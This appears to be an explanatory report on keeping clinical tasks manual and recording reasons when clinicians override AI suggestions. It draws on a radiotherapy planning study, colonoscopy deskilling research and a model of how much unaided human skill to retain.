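# Do-not-automate lists and recorded reasons for overriding AI in clinical work

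## What do-not-automate lists and override rationales are

A do-not-automate list is an organisation's list of tasks that people must perform, with a note beside each task on what artificial intelligence (AI) may and may not do. An override rationale is the brief reason a clinician records after rejecting or materially changing an AI system's proposal in a case where a mistake could do serious harm. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long study in which staff at a North American cancer service came up with both. They worried that the software that made them faster was also weakening the skills they would need when it failed.

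A radiotherapy department, which treats cancer by aiming radiation at tumours, might put "treatment plans for patients with unusual anatomy" on its do-not-automate list. Staff would then draw up those plans by hand, and a note beside the entry might allow software only to check the finished plans against dose limits. For all other patients, the software would write the first draft. If a doctor rejected one of those drafts, the reason they recorded would be an override rationale, such as "Earlier radiation to the spine; this plan gives the cord too much."

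### Suggestions, overrides and exceptions

An AI suggestion is any output of an AI system that proposes a finding, diagnosis, plan, order or action for a patient, such as a drug dose or a circle round a shadow on a mammogram. In radiotherapy it is often a whole treatment plan. The radiation oncologist is the doctor in charge of the patient's care, the medical physicist looks after the machines, and the dosimetrist designs the plan, which must deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing the healthy organs around it. Software can help because records of earlier patients show how much sparing is achievable. Physics World describes one product, Plan AI, which uses data from thousands of past treatments to predict the lowest possible dose to healthy tissue for each new patient. Planners then use that prediction to set goals for the final plan.

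A clinician overrides an AI suggestion by rejecting it or materially changing it. Tidying a detail before signing would not count. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers will have to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Article 14 does not require anyone to record the reason for an override. The rules start to apply in December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

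The Act labels systems "high-risk", but an override is high-risk when a wrong decision in that particular case, by the clinician or the AI, could cause serious or irreversible harm. A doctor may override the same system twenty times in a month and face such stakes only once. A clinician can make a wrong acceptance, by following a suggestion they should have rejected, or a wrong override, by rejecting one they should have followed. Either can hurt a patient, so a rise in overrides is not in itself an improvement.

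An override is easy to confuse with a list exception, which is a recorded, time-limited permission from the list's owner to use AI for a task on the do-not-automate list. The clinician treating the patient decides on an override. For example, one radiation oncologist told Ehsan and colleagues about ignoring the software's plan for a palliative patient (one whose treatment aims at comfort, not cure) with unusual anatomy. If the hospital had put such cases on a do-not-automate list, the software would have drafted no plan and the doctor would have had nothing to override. If the only dosimetrist who can plan those cases by hand then fell ill, the head of department could make a list exception by allowing AI drafts for a fortnight.

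### Automation bias and deskilling

One of the two problems behind the proposals is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In its position paper *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, the European Society for Organ Transplantation links this bias to the way a software recommendation can seem more objective than a clinician's own judgment, or easier to defend afterwards, even when the clinician's judgment is better. The society thinks the risk is greater for less experienced clinicians and in complex or hurried situations.

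The problem also arises in radiotherapy, where the tumour and nearby organs must be outlined on a scan, a task called contouring, before anyone can plan a dose. AI now does much of the first drawing, and a review of the field, *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026), points out that the outlines look complete and plausible when they reach the doctor. The doctor then has to look for reasons to doubt them, whereas an unmarked scan would have required a full examination.

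Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from upskilling inhibition, where trainees never acquire the skill because the software has always done the hard part for them. Hospitals have reason to care about both, since drawing treatment plans by hand keeps a veteran dosimetrist in practice and may be the only way a new one learns to recognise a bad plan. Natali and colleagues also found a lack of systematic evidence on how, when and for whom AI causes deskilling in health care. Early studies point to losses among physicians, as Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?*. In a US survey that Lenharo cites, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

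Some skills may be safe to lose. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade said, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. His example is a good reason not to keep every old technique on a list out of habit. But Chehade was judging with hindsight, and a department choosing tasks today cannot know which skills future tools will make unnecessary.

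The tasks that belong on a list are therefore the fragile ones. A task is fragile if doing it safely depends on human skill or judgment that automation could weaken and that would be hard to restore when needed. The phrase "fragile tasks" comes from Ehsan and colleagues, who do not define it.

A group at the Santander bank's AI laboratory has tried to put a number on a similar idea. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, score whole job roles on several risks before a firm automates them. For the loss of tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people build up through practice and cannot fully write down, they use a weighted sum in which every term runs from 0 to 1:

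risk = 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

Codifiability is the degree to which written instructions can capture the work. A role that scores 0.70 or more stays with a human, and the firm then documents its rationale and reviews the decision every year. In the bank's own example, a senior role with five years' experience, a high level of expert judgment and serious consequences for error scores about 0.56, too low for this test to protect it. The weights come from a consensus inside the laboratory, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues expect other industries to set their own. They have applied the method to stylised job profiles, so it gives hospitals a way to think about fragility but no evidence about patients.

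### A year with an AI planning system

Both tools came out of one hospital system with five sites, where Ehsan and colleagues followed the first twelve months of routine use of a treatment-planning system. They call the system RadPlan to conceal the product's identity. It produces an initial dose plan, which clinicians review and adjust. The researchers posted their account in January 2026 and published it that April in the proceedings of CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. According to Physics World, one of the researchers, the physicist Todd McNutt, co-founded the company that developed Plan AI. The researchers describe RadPlan only as third-party commercial software, and nothing in the study links it to Plan AI.

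Forty-two people took part: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists and 8 hospital administrators. The researchers observed 52 think-aloud sessions, in which staff explained their reasoning as they worked on the system. They held 24 interviews, spread over the early, middle and late months. They also held five workshops, in months 2, 3, 5 or 6 (the paper gives both), 8 and 11. They transcribed 63 hours of talk, then coded the transcripts and compared them repeatedly until they had identified themes.

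RadPlan did well on the measures the hospital tracked. Planning became 15% faster, the plans got slightly better and staff reported more confidence. One administrator called the numbers "gold". But in observation sessions, researchers saw that one dosimetrist, who normally drew up three or four candidate plans by hand, often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. The dosimetrist told them it was tempting just to accept it. Several other dosimetrists also explored fewer alternatives than before. Nobody would have noticed this from the performance figures, because no errors followed and plan quality stayed within acceptable bounds.

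Senior staff described a change in their own judgment. "My intuition is rusting," said one radiation oncologist, who used to sense at once when something was off in a complex plan and now did so less often. A physicist said the software's plans had all begun to look right, even the imperfect ones. Ehsan and colleagues called this gradual dulling of expert judgment "intuition rust". The effect varied with experience. Veterans seemed to know when to distrust RadPlan, while less experienced staff sometimes felt secure with it even in complex cases.

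The complaints became more concrete around the middle of the year. By month 9, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand, and one of them expected to struggle with the caseload without RadPlan. During a workshop, the researchers asked "a couple of" dosimetrists to build a plan from scratch without AI. They managed it, but took longer than they used to and felt uncomfortable.

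A few people had already found their own remedies. One made at least one plan a week without the software, which is a simple form of AI-off practice (scheduled work or drills done without AI to maintain or test a skill). A physicist ran a weekly bet in which the team predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and the closest guess won a free coffee. The hospital backed neither habit. When a physicist argued for protected time to practise manual planning, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

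Radiotherapy staff elsewhere have been happier with AI. King's College London's *Healthcare professionals welcome AI in cancer treatment* summarises interview-style research on tools that draft the outlines of healthy organs, and the professionals in it were overwhelmingly positive. Those tools took over routine first drafts and left judgment, correction and accountability with people, whereas RadPlan drafts the plan itself, which may explain part of the contrast. Staff can still lose skill to a tool they like, and RadPlan's users also liked theirs at first.

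### Where the two tools came from

After a few months, staff wanted a better way to judge RadPlan's suggestions, and the researchers added a log of who did what, when and why on each plan. In the log, clinicians read colleagues' reasons for departing from the AI, and some began to wonder whether their own quick approvals meant they were paying less attention. The log served as an informal trial of recording reasons before anyone proposed making it a rule.

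In the fourth workshop, in month 8, participants looked for routines that would protect their skills without disrupting the working day. Among other ideas, they proposed periodic drills in planning without AI, brief recorded rationales for high-risk overrides, and living do-not-automate lists for fragile tasks. Ehsan and colleagues trace the lists to a radiation oncologist's remark that "some decisions should never be algorithmic". A living list has an owner, review dates and stated conditions for adding and removing entries, but the participants left those details open. They also did not draft a sample list or a form for the rationale.

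Ehsan and colleagues then turned the workshop ideas into a framework with three steps: sense, contain and recover. Sensing means noticing a drift in behaviour before it harms anyone. The signals are simple, such as a borderline plan that someone approved with a single click, or an approval with no colleague's reasoning attached. One radiation oncologist's personal rule was that three rubber-stamped cases in a row called for a review with the AI off. Containing means stopping the drift at the point of decision, for example by having a colleague review the case without AI or requiring a second person to confirm it. Recovering means rebuilding the skill through manual drills and by setting aside time saved by the software for practice within the department.

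The do-not-automate list works mainly as containment. It keeps AI away from the tasks where a loss of skill would do the most damage, without anyone having to spot a warning sign first. It should also help with recovery, since staff who still plan certain cases by hand get regular practice. Ehsan and colleagues count missing override rationales among the warning signs, and they put logs of overrides under recovery, where developers can use them to update the model. Clinicians can learn from the same cases. One radiation oncologist described taking disagreements with the AI to tumour boards, the meetings where specialists discuss difficult patients, to remind everyone of the system's limits.

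The framework uses the word "override" too loosely for a hospital policy. In one worked example, a one-click approval triggers a review with the AI off, after which staff "record an override" and ask another clinician for a rationale. If the reviewer agrees with the AI, there was no override. In another example, the system blocks a plan until a second clinician justifies it in writing, so the note gives a reason for accepting a suggestion. Such a note may well be worth having, but filing it with the override rationales would make disagreement with the AI look more common than it was.

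### How far the study tested them

To assess the framework, Ehsan and colleagues held two further workshops using scenarios that participants helped write. The first had seven participants from radiotherapy, all new to the study: three radiation oncologists, two physicists, a dosimetrist and an administrator. In their scenario, a junior dosimetrist has stopped making alternative plans and a senior doctor is clicking through approvals "like email". The group's remedies included a living do-not-automate list for complex cases, monthly planning drills without AI, a red dot to flag instant approvals, and a second clinician to review and annotate high-risk plans.

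The other workshop had ten software professionals: five developers, three user-experience researchers and two engineering managers. They imagined an AI coding assistant whose tax calculation passes every test but rounds pennies the wrong way, so they reserved critical financial code for people. The idea of a list therefore made sense to professionals outside medicine, which is some evidence that it is easy to grasp.

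Neither group put its remedies into practice. Ehsan and colleagues report "envisioned outcomes", meaning what participants expected to happen. The line "I feel like a doctor again" is from the senior doctor in the radiotherapy scenario. Nobody counted errors, timed the extra work or tested whether anyone's planning improved.

The participants thought workload was the most likely cause of failure. In the month-8 workshop, some had already marked draft questions from the framework as too burdensome for their existing meetings. At the assessment stage, a physicist said, "It has to live in our existing workflows or it dies," and an engineer worried about it becoming "ceremony". To keep the routine small, the participants proposed that staff review one override log per clinical round (or, for programmers, per sprint, a short fixed block of work), take turns as "craft champion", and add completed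 drills to quality dashboards that managers already read. They did not estimate how many minutes a review would take or how many overrides a department would generate.

The evidence of skill loss is limited to staff's accounts of themselves, the researchers' observations and one informal exercise with a couple of people. The paper reports no timed test of manual planning from before RadPlan was introduced and no comparison group that worked without it. The log of reasons was introduced partway through the year, so the later accounts come from people experiencing two changes at once. The study set out to record experience in depth, and Ehsan and colleagues leave it to later work to measure how fast skills fade and how long they take to return. They outline a trial comparing teams that use the framework with teams that do not, tracking skill retention and decision quality over time. They advise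 departments that adopt the framework to start small and assess the results after three to six months.

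## Evidence that clinicians lose skills when AI does the task

To show that a task is fragile, a service would need to know how much worse its staff do the task unaided after working with AI, and how long they take to recover. The radiotherapy staff described such a loss, but nobody had tested them before the software arrived. There is better evidence from colonoscopy. An endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can draw a box on the screen around anything that resembles one. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A fall in this rate matters to patients because higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

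### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were part of a trial in which the AI switched on automatically or stayed off depending on the date, so doctors who used it regularly also continued to work without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

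The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. The rate fell at all four centres, most steeply at the one with the highest starting rate, 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain part of that centre's drop, because an unusually good quarter tends to be followed by a worse one.

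In the same months, examinations with the AI switched on had a detection rate of 25.3%, which was higher than the 22.4% without it but no better than the doctors' 28.4% before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues point out that some trials may therefore have overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. A comment in the same journal, quoted by Scimex, called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

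### Objections to the study, and the reply

The patients differed between the two periods. The later group was younger (median age 59 against 62) and included more men (45.4% against 38.0%). Men have more adenomas and younger people have fewer, so these differences have opposite effects on the expected number of adenomas, and adjusting for them hardly changed the result. But the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination, and no adjustment can correct for that missing information. The four centres also became much busier, going from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, after Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022 and freed room for people on the waiting list.

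Doctors with longer patient lists may hurry. Budzyń and colleagues could not check for this because they had no record of withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. They list this among their limitations. Doctors can miss lesions because they look for less time or because they no longer recognise a flat adenoma. A department would deal with hurrying by protecting appointment times and with lost skill by retraining.

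Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) add in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the secondary outcomes did not significantly decline, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it looks for the average number of adenomas per examination, which fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about the same proportion as the main result, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.071). The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, because the number found per examination barely changed (0.062 and 0.063). However, they are so rare that the data cannot rule out a change of almost half in either direction. The study therefore gives fair evidence that the doctors found fewer adenomas, but no evidence that they missed more of the dangerous ones.

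In their December 2025 reply to three letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials, but did not discuss withdrawal times or the secondary outcomes. In one of the letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a milder reading. They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, for instance to exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this "skill reallocation" unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities it will need when the tool is absent or wrong.

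Lack of practice is an odd explanation for what happened in Poland. The doctors did 648 unaided examinations in the second period, not far short of the 795 in the first, and decades of skill would be unlikely to fade in three months at that level of practice. A change in how they searched the screen seems more likely. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another of the letters, cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was running, as if they were waiting for the AI's box to appear. If that habit carries over to days without AI, detection will fall even though the underlying skill is intact, and a manager could not tell from the detection rate alone whether skill had been lost.

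### Studies that found no lasting loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers analysed 5,013 examinations and calculated the share in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

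| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval on the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12, which is consistent with a modest loss but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. Mori, who worked on both studies, and the rest of the Norwegian team suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations in the same weeks as their AI-assisted ones, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using AI altogether, so the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. If so, spotting polyps would not count as a fragile skill, because doctors can regain it without much trouble after AI weakens it.

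The Norwegian result may have other explanations. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. Perhaps they paid it little attention, in which case using it would have had little effect on their skills. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a change among the less experienced doctors.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single Japanese centre for three years after it put AI in half its examination rooms. The study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of 25% or more kept improving, and the others' rates stayed the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning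 and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that developers of the AI system were on the research team. Doctors could also have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill.

A letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), noted that in the Japanese data, doctors working without AI found more of the larger adenomas than doctors working with it, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter's explanation is that the boxes distract doctors with trivial lesions. This would be a harm that occurs while doctors use AI, not a lasting loss of skill, but it is a reason not to rely on the adenoma detection rate alone.

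Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy because few researchers in other specialties have tested clinicians after taking the AI away. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases for studies from any specialty. Of the nine studies he appraised in detail, only the Polish one measured skill retention, and he did not include the Norwegian or Japanese work. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, had eight radiology residents score lung damage on chest X-rays. The residents made smaller errors and agreed with one another more when AI helped them. Savardi and colleagues also checked whether the residents noticed bad AI scores, a test of automation bias, but never retested them without the tool. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in ultrasound.

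A study in general practice also hints at skill gain. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a tool reviewed clinicians' decisions during each visit and showed a red alert for a likely error. Over time, clinicians who saw the alerts made fewer of the errors that would trigger one. They may have learned from the tool, or taken more care because they knew it was checking their decisions. Telling which would require a period with the tool switched off.

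### Trainees who never acquire the skill

The studies of experienced clinicians cannot show what happens to trainees who have used AI from the start. Natali and colleagues' "upskilling inhibition" is also called "never-skilling", which Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, links to being introduced to AI too early in training. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, add "mis-skilling", where a trainee learns a flawed method that seems correct.

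Experiments outside medicine show that using AI can leave people with weaker skills. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises one by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students with an unrestricted AI tutor did better than a no-AI group on practice problems but worse when they later had to work alone. A version of the tutor that guided students through the problem removed most of the harm. In a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, programmers with access to AI understood an unfamiliar software library less well than those without it. By contrast, Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of dozens of classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

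The only direct comparison of medical trainees is encouraging but very small. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three new endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had not. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also seemed to spend about a minute longer looking, though withdrawal times were missing for 38% of examinations. The percentages are precise because they come from 6,000 patients, but with only three doctors in each group, one unusually careful person could account for much of the gap.

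A department can compare experienced clinicians with their own earlier scores and offer a refresher to those who have lost a skill. Trainees have no earlier score, so the department must compare them with a fixed standard. Those who fall short need to be taught the skill from the beginning, with enough unaided cases to learn what normal and abnormal look like. Results achieved with AI are a poor substitute for a test without it. The less experienced Norwegian clinicians found polyps in 39.5% of patients with AI, but their adjusted rate returned to its starting level once the AI was removed.

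### How fast unused skills fade

Psychologists studied skill loss long before doctors had AI. The standard source is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, who pooled earlier research on people who stopped using a skill. Its main result, as reported in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), is that skills decay with disuse, and that cognitive and accuracy-based skills decay faster than physical ones.

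Airline pilots are the best-studied workers who have handed a skilled job to a machine. Casner and colleagues tested them in simulators in 2014. The pilots' physical control of the aircraft had held up fairly well, but they had become worse at the thinking that manual flight requires, including keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. This gives hospitals a reason not to assume that a long career protects a skill the clinician hasn't used recently.

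Regulators have responded to this concern by requiring minimum amounts of practice. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Reactor operators also take an annual test. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, but government auditors found in 2016 that it lacked a good way to know how often pilots did so.

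None of these numbers can be applied to clinical work. Arthur and colleagues studied people who had stopped practising. Clinicians who work with AI still do part of the task every day, so their skills could decay more slowly, or only in the part the AI has taken over. Pilots practise in simulators that reproduce rare emergencies and show the result at once. An endoscopist who misses an adenoma may not find out for years, so unaided procedures may teach less than the same number of landings. Medical cases also vary more than runway approaches, so three unaided cases a quarter might be plenty for a simple scan but far too few for a radiotherapy plan with unusual anatomy.

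There is even less evidence for AI-off practice in medicine. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it to health-care organisations, and Levartovsky and Kopylov want AI-off sessions for trainees, but neither letter cites a trial of such practice. The colonoscopy studies provide an unplanned test. The Polish doctors did almost half their examinations without AI and their unaided detection still fell, whereas the Japanese centre kept AI out of half its rooms and saw no decline. Working without AI may therefore do little by itself if clinicians keep the same habits. The content of the sessions probably matters more, especially whether someone tells clinicians afterwards what they missed.

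A less burdensome option is to have clinicians examine the image before they see the AI's marks. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of AI for finding lung nodules on CT scans, argues that this order preserves radiologists' own diagnostic skill, but the studies it pools measured accuracy and reading time, not skill over the years. Reading first added an average of 78 seconds per scan, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no extra time.

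### A model of how much skill to keep

Gan and Gan (September 2026) tried to work out how much human skill an organisation needs in reserve. They call this skill verification capacity, meaning the ability to detect a particular kind of error without the usual automated checker. Their examples come from software and other safety-critical work, but the arithmetic would also apply to any clinical task that consists of finding something, such as a tumour on a scan.

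They start by measuring how well a person tells bad cases from good ones. Counting only the errors caught would not do, because someone who rejected everything would score 100%. They therefore use a standard index that also takes account of false alarms:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 5% becomes −1.645. People who catch half the errors and raise false alarms on 5% of the clean cases have a d′ of 1.645.

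The square of d′ behaves like a quantity of evidence, and evidence from independent sources adds up:

d′² = what an untrained person could see + trained skill + the checker's contribution

If the same staff catch 91.1% of errors with the checker working, their d′² is 8.96, compared with 2.71 without it, so the checker contributes 6.25. An untrained person would score 0.25, so the staff's own skill is 2.71 minus 0.25, or 2.46. To catch 90% of errors without the checker, they would need a skill of 8.31, more than three times what they have.

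Skill also changes over time. What remains next month is the share that survives plus whatever new practice adds. If the checker fails and retraining takes several months to have any effect, staff must start with more than the minimum:

skill needed at the start = skill required ÷ q^(L − 1)

In this formula, q is the share of skill that survives each month and L is the number of months before retraining helps. If 90% survives each month and retraining takes four months to help, staff need 1.37 times the required skill on the day the checker fails. In the example, that raises the skill they need that day from 8.31 to about 11.4, which corresponds to catching about 96% of errors unaided. A department that wanted never to drop below 90% would have to set its pass mark at 96%. The 90% survival rate and the four-month delay are assumptions that Gan and Gan chose for illustration.

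They then simulate three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each organisation minimises the combined cost of practice and undetected errors.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with checker | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
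| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the simulation, an hour of human practice adds less when a better checker is working, so the organisation with the best checker stops practising altogether. This happens without anyone being careless, because letting the skill go has the lowest average cost. Checker failures are uncommon, but the results are very bad when one happens. Requiring that organisation to always keep enough skill to catch half of errors would add about 15% to its costs.

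The model is useful to a hospital because it separates these two aims. A department that wants the best average result may reasonably keep little manual work, but one that must treat patients safely during an outage needs a minimum level of unaided skill, whatever its average results. It could also postpone cases or bring in a second checker, which may cost less than practice. The model leaves out automation bias and assumes that a better checker makes human skill less valuable. With some tools the opposite is true, because only an expert can interpret the output.

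### What a service can measure itself

A department has to measure how well its staff work without the AI before switching it on, because nobody can reconstruct that baseline later. It can give staff a set of normal and abnormal past cases with confirmed answers, and record misses, false alarms and the time each person takes. It can then repeat the test at intervals with the AI off, using new cases of similar difficulty. For a task such as radiotherapy planning, which produces a plan rather than a yes-or-no answer, it could have staff plan old cases from scratch and score the results for quality and time.

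Gan and Gan also suggest testing staff with the AI, and the AI alone, on the same cases. If staff using the AI do worse than expected from the scores of staff alone and the AI alone, they may be deferring to the tool or failing to use what it offers. Van de Sande and colleagues likewise want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, because good results with AI can hide a decline in unaided performance.

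Small tests can detect only large losses of skill. A test with 100 abnormal and 100 normal cases can distinguish someone who catches half of errors from someone who catches 90%, but its margin of error is far too wide to detect a loss of a tenth of their skill. Routine figures are also limited by sample size. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, a department would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. It could reach that number by combining all its doctors' procedures, but would rarely have enough to judge a single doctor.

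To address the criticisms of the Polish study, a clinic would also need to record patients' age and sex, the reason for the examination, the time spent looking, the seriousness of what the doctor found and how busy the clinic was. A hospital group could also switch on the AI at its sites on different dates, in random order, and use the sites still waiting as a comparison.

It would help to compare how staff perform in formal tests and on ordinary days when the AI is off. Those who do well in the test but miss more on ordinary days probably still have the skill but have stopped looking as hard. Those who do badly in both need practice, and the department could follow the rule for reactor operators by having them work under supervision until they pass again. The department could judge how hard the skill is to restore from how long they take to pass.

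## Choosing the tasks that stay manual

Testing staff without AI shows a department which skills they are losing, but the department still has to decide which ones are worth keeping. Patients lose the help of software if every task stays manual, but if none do, nobody will be able to spot a bad treatment plan or take over in an outage. Professionals disagree about which tasks should stay manual, so a department needs reasons it can write down and check later.

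### Where professionals draw the line

For *Utopia versus dystopia* (2022), Aquino, Rogers and colleagues interviewed 72 people who develop, sell, use or regulate health-care AI, including 22 clinicians, 17 regulatory experts and 10 developers. A few opposed any automation of clinical work because they thought automating even simple tasks would lead to automating whole jobs. A few others thought software should do anything it can, some of them only if it improved patients' outcomes.

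Most people wanted to automate some tasks, but they differed on how to choose them. Some would give machines the simple, repetitive work and keep the complex, variable work for people. Others would keep tasks that involve caring for a patient directly. These criteria can conflict. A difficult scan would go to a person under the first but possibly to a machine under the second, while a routine phone call to a frightened patient would go to a machine under the first and a person under the second.

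Participants' opinions did not divide by profession, so a hospital cannot settle which tasks should stay manual by adding another kind of expert to the committee. Only three of the 72 participants were consumer representatives, so the study is a poor guide to what patients want. Many participants were also speculating, since few health services were using AI at the time.

When participants described tasks that people should keep, they mentioned prestige and personal reward as well as complexity. Prestige and reward reflect what clinicians enjoy and have little to do with safety. A list based on them could keep the interesting work manual and automate the dull work that trainees learn from. One screening manager made this point about the "rats and mice" of the job, meaning the small routine cases. Aquino and colleagues recommend automating the tasks best suited to it, but also checking which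 mundane tasks people need to develop higher skills. When a dull task is also good training, a department will have to choose between these recommendations.

They also separate whether a machine can do a task from whether it should. Judgments about what machines can do go out of date quickly. One clinician in the study said of abstract reasoning that "no computer, no ML [machine learning] is going to be able to do that". But in a trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning on written cases, against 74% for physicians using their usual resources. Medical Economics reports that a later model, o3, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases. Twenty internal-medicine physicians scored 15.9% on the 302 cases they reviewed.

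### Four reasons for listing a task

A department may list a task because the AI is not good enough at it. That judgment applies to one product, used on certain patients at a certain date, so test results from elsewhere may not settle it. Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* that success with one condition, setting and task is very weak evidence of success with another. They cite analyses in which fewer than 6% of externally validated radiology models kept their original performance. The department therefore has to test the tool on its own patients, and should say in advance what result would take the task off the list. Once a new version achieves that result, this reason for listing the task no longer applies.

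Another reason to keep a task manual is that people must remain able to take over. Better AI does not remove this need and may make it harder to meet. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best checker had the least prepared staff. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) warn in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* that AI could make health systems more fragile by introducing single points of failure. The need would end only if the department had another backup, such as a second system that does not share the first one's faults, a neighbouring hospital with spare staff, or the option of postponing the work.

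The law or professional duty may also require a person to answer for the result. A more accurate model does not change that, though a new law could. That person does not have to do the work by hand. A radiation oncologist can take responsibility for a plan that software drafted if they can judge whether it is good. Sánchez reports the ethicist Daniel Sokol's recommendation that clinicians should be able to defend accepting or rejecting AI advice on grounds other than that a machine produced it. If nobody in the department could do that for a certain kind of plan, that kind of plan should stay manual. Otherwise, a named approver is enough.

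Finally, the work may have value in itself to patients or staff. A patient may want to hear from a person that their cancer has returned, even if a machine could phrase the news well. The department should ask patients whether they want this, and ask again every few years. Staff may value a task because it makes the job worth doing. That is a legitimate reason to keep the task manual if it helps a hospital keep its dosimetrists, but the department should record it openly and not present it as patient safety.

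The reason recorded for keeping a task manual affects when that task should come off the list. Suppose a department lists complex re-irradiation plans, which give a second course of radiation to an area that has already had one. If the recorded reason is that the software handles earlier doses badly, the entry should go when a new version handles them well. But if staff must also be able to make these plans during an outage, they will still need practice after the upgrade.

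### Six questions about each task

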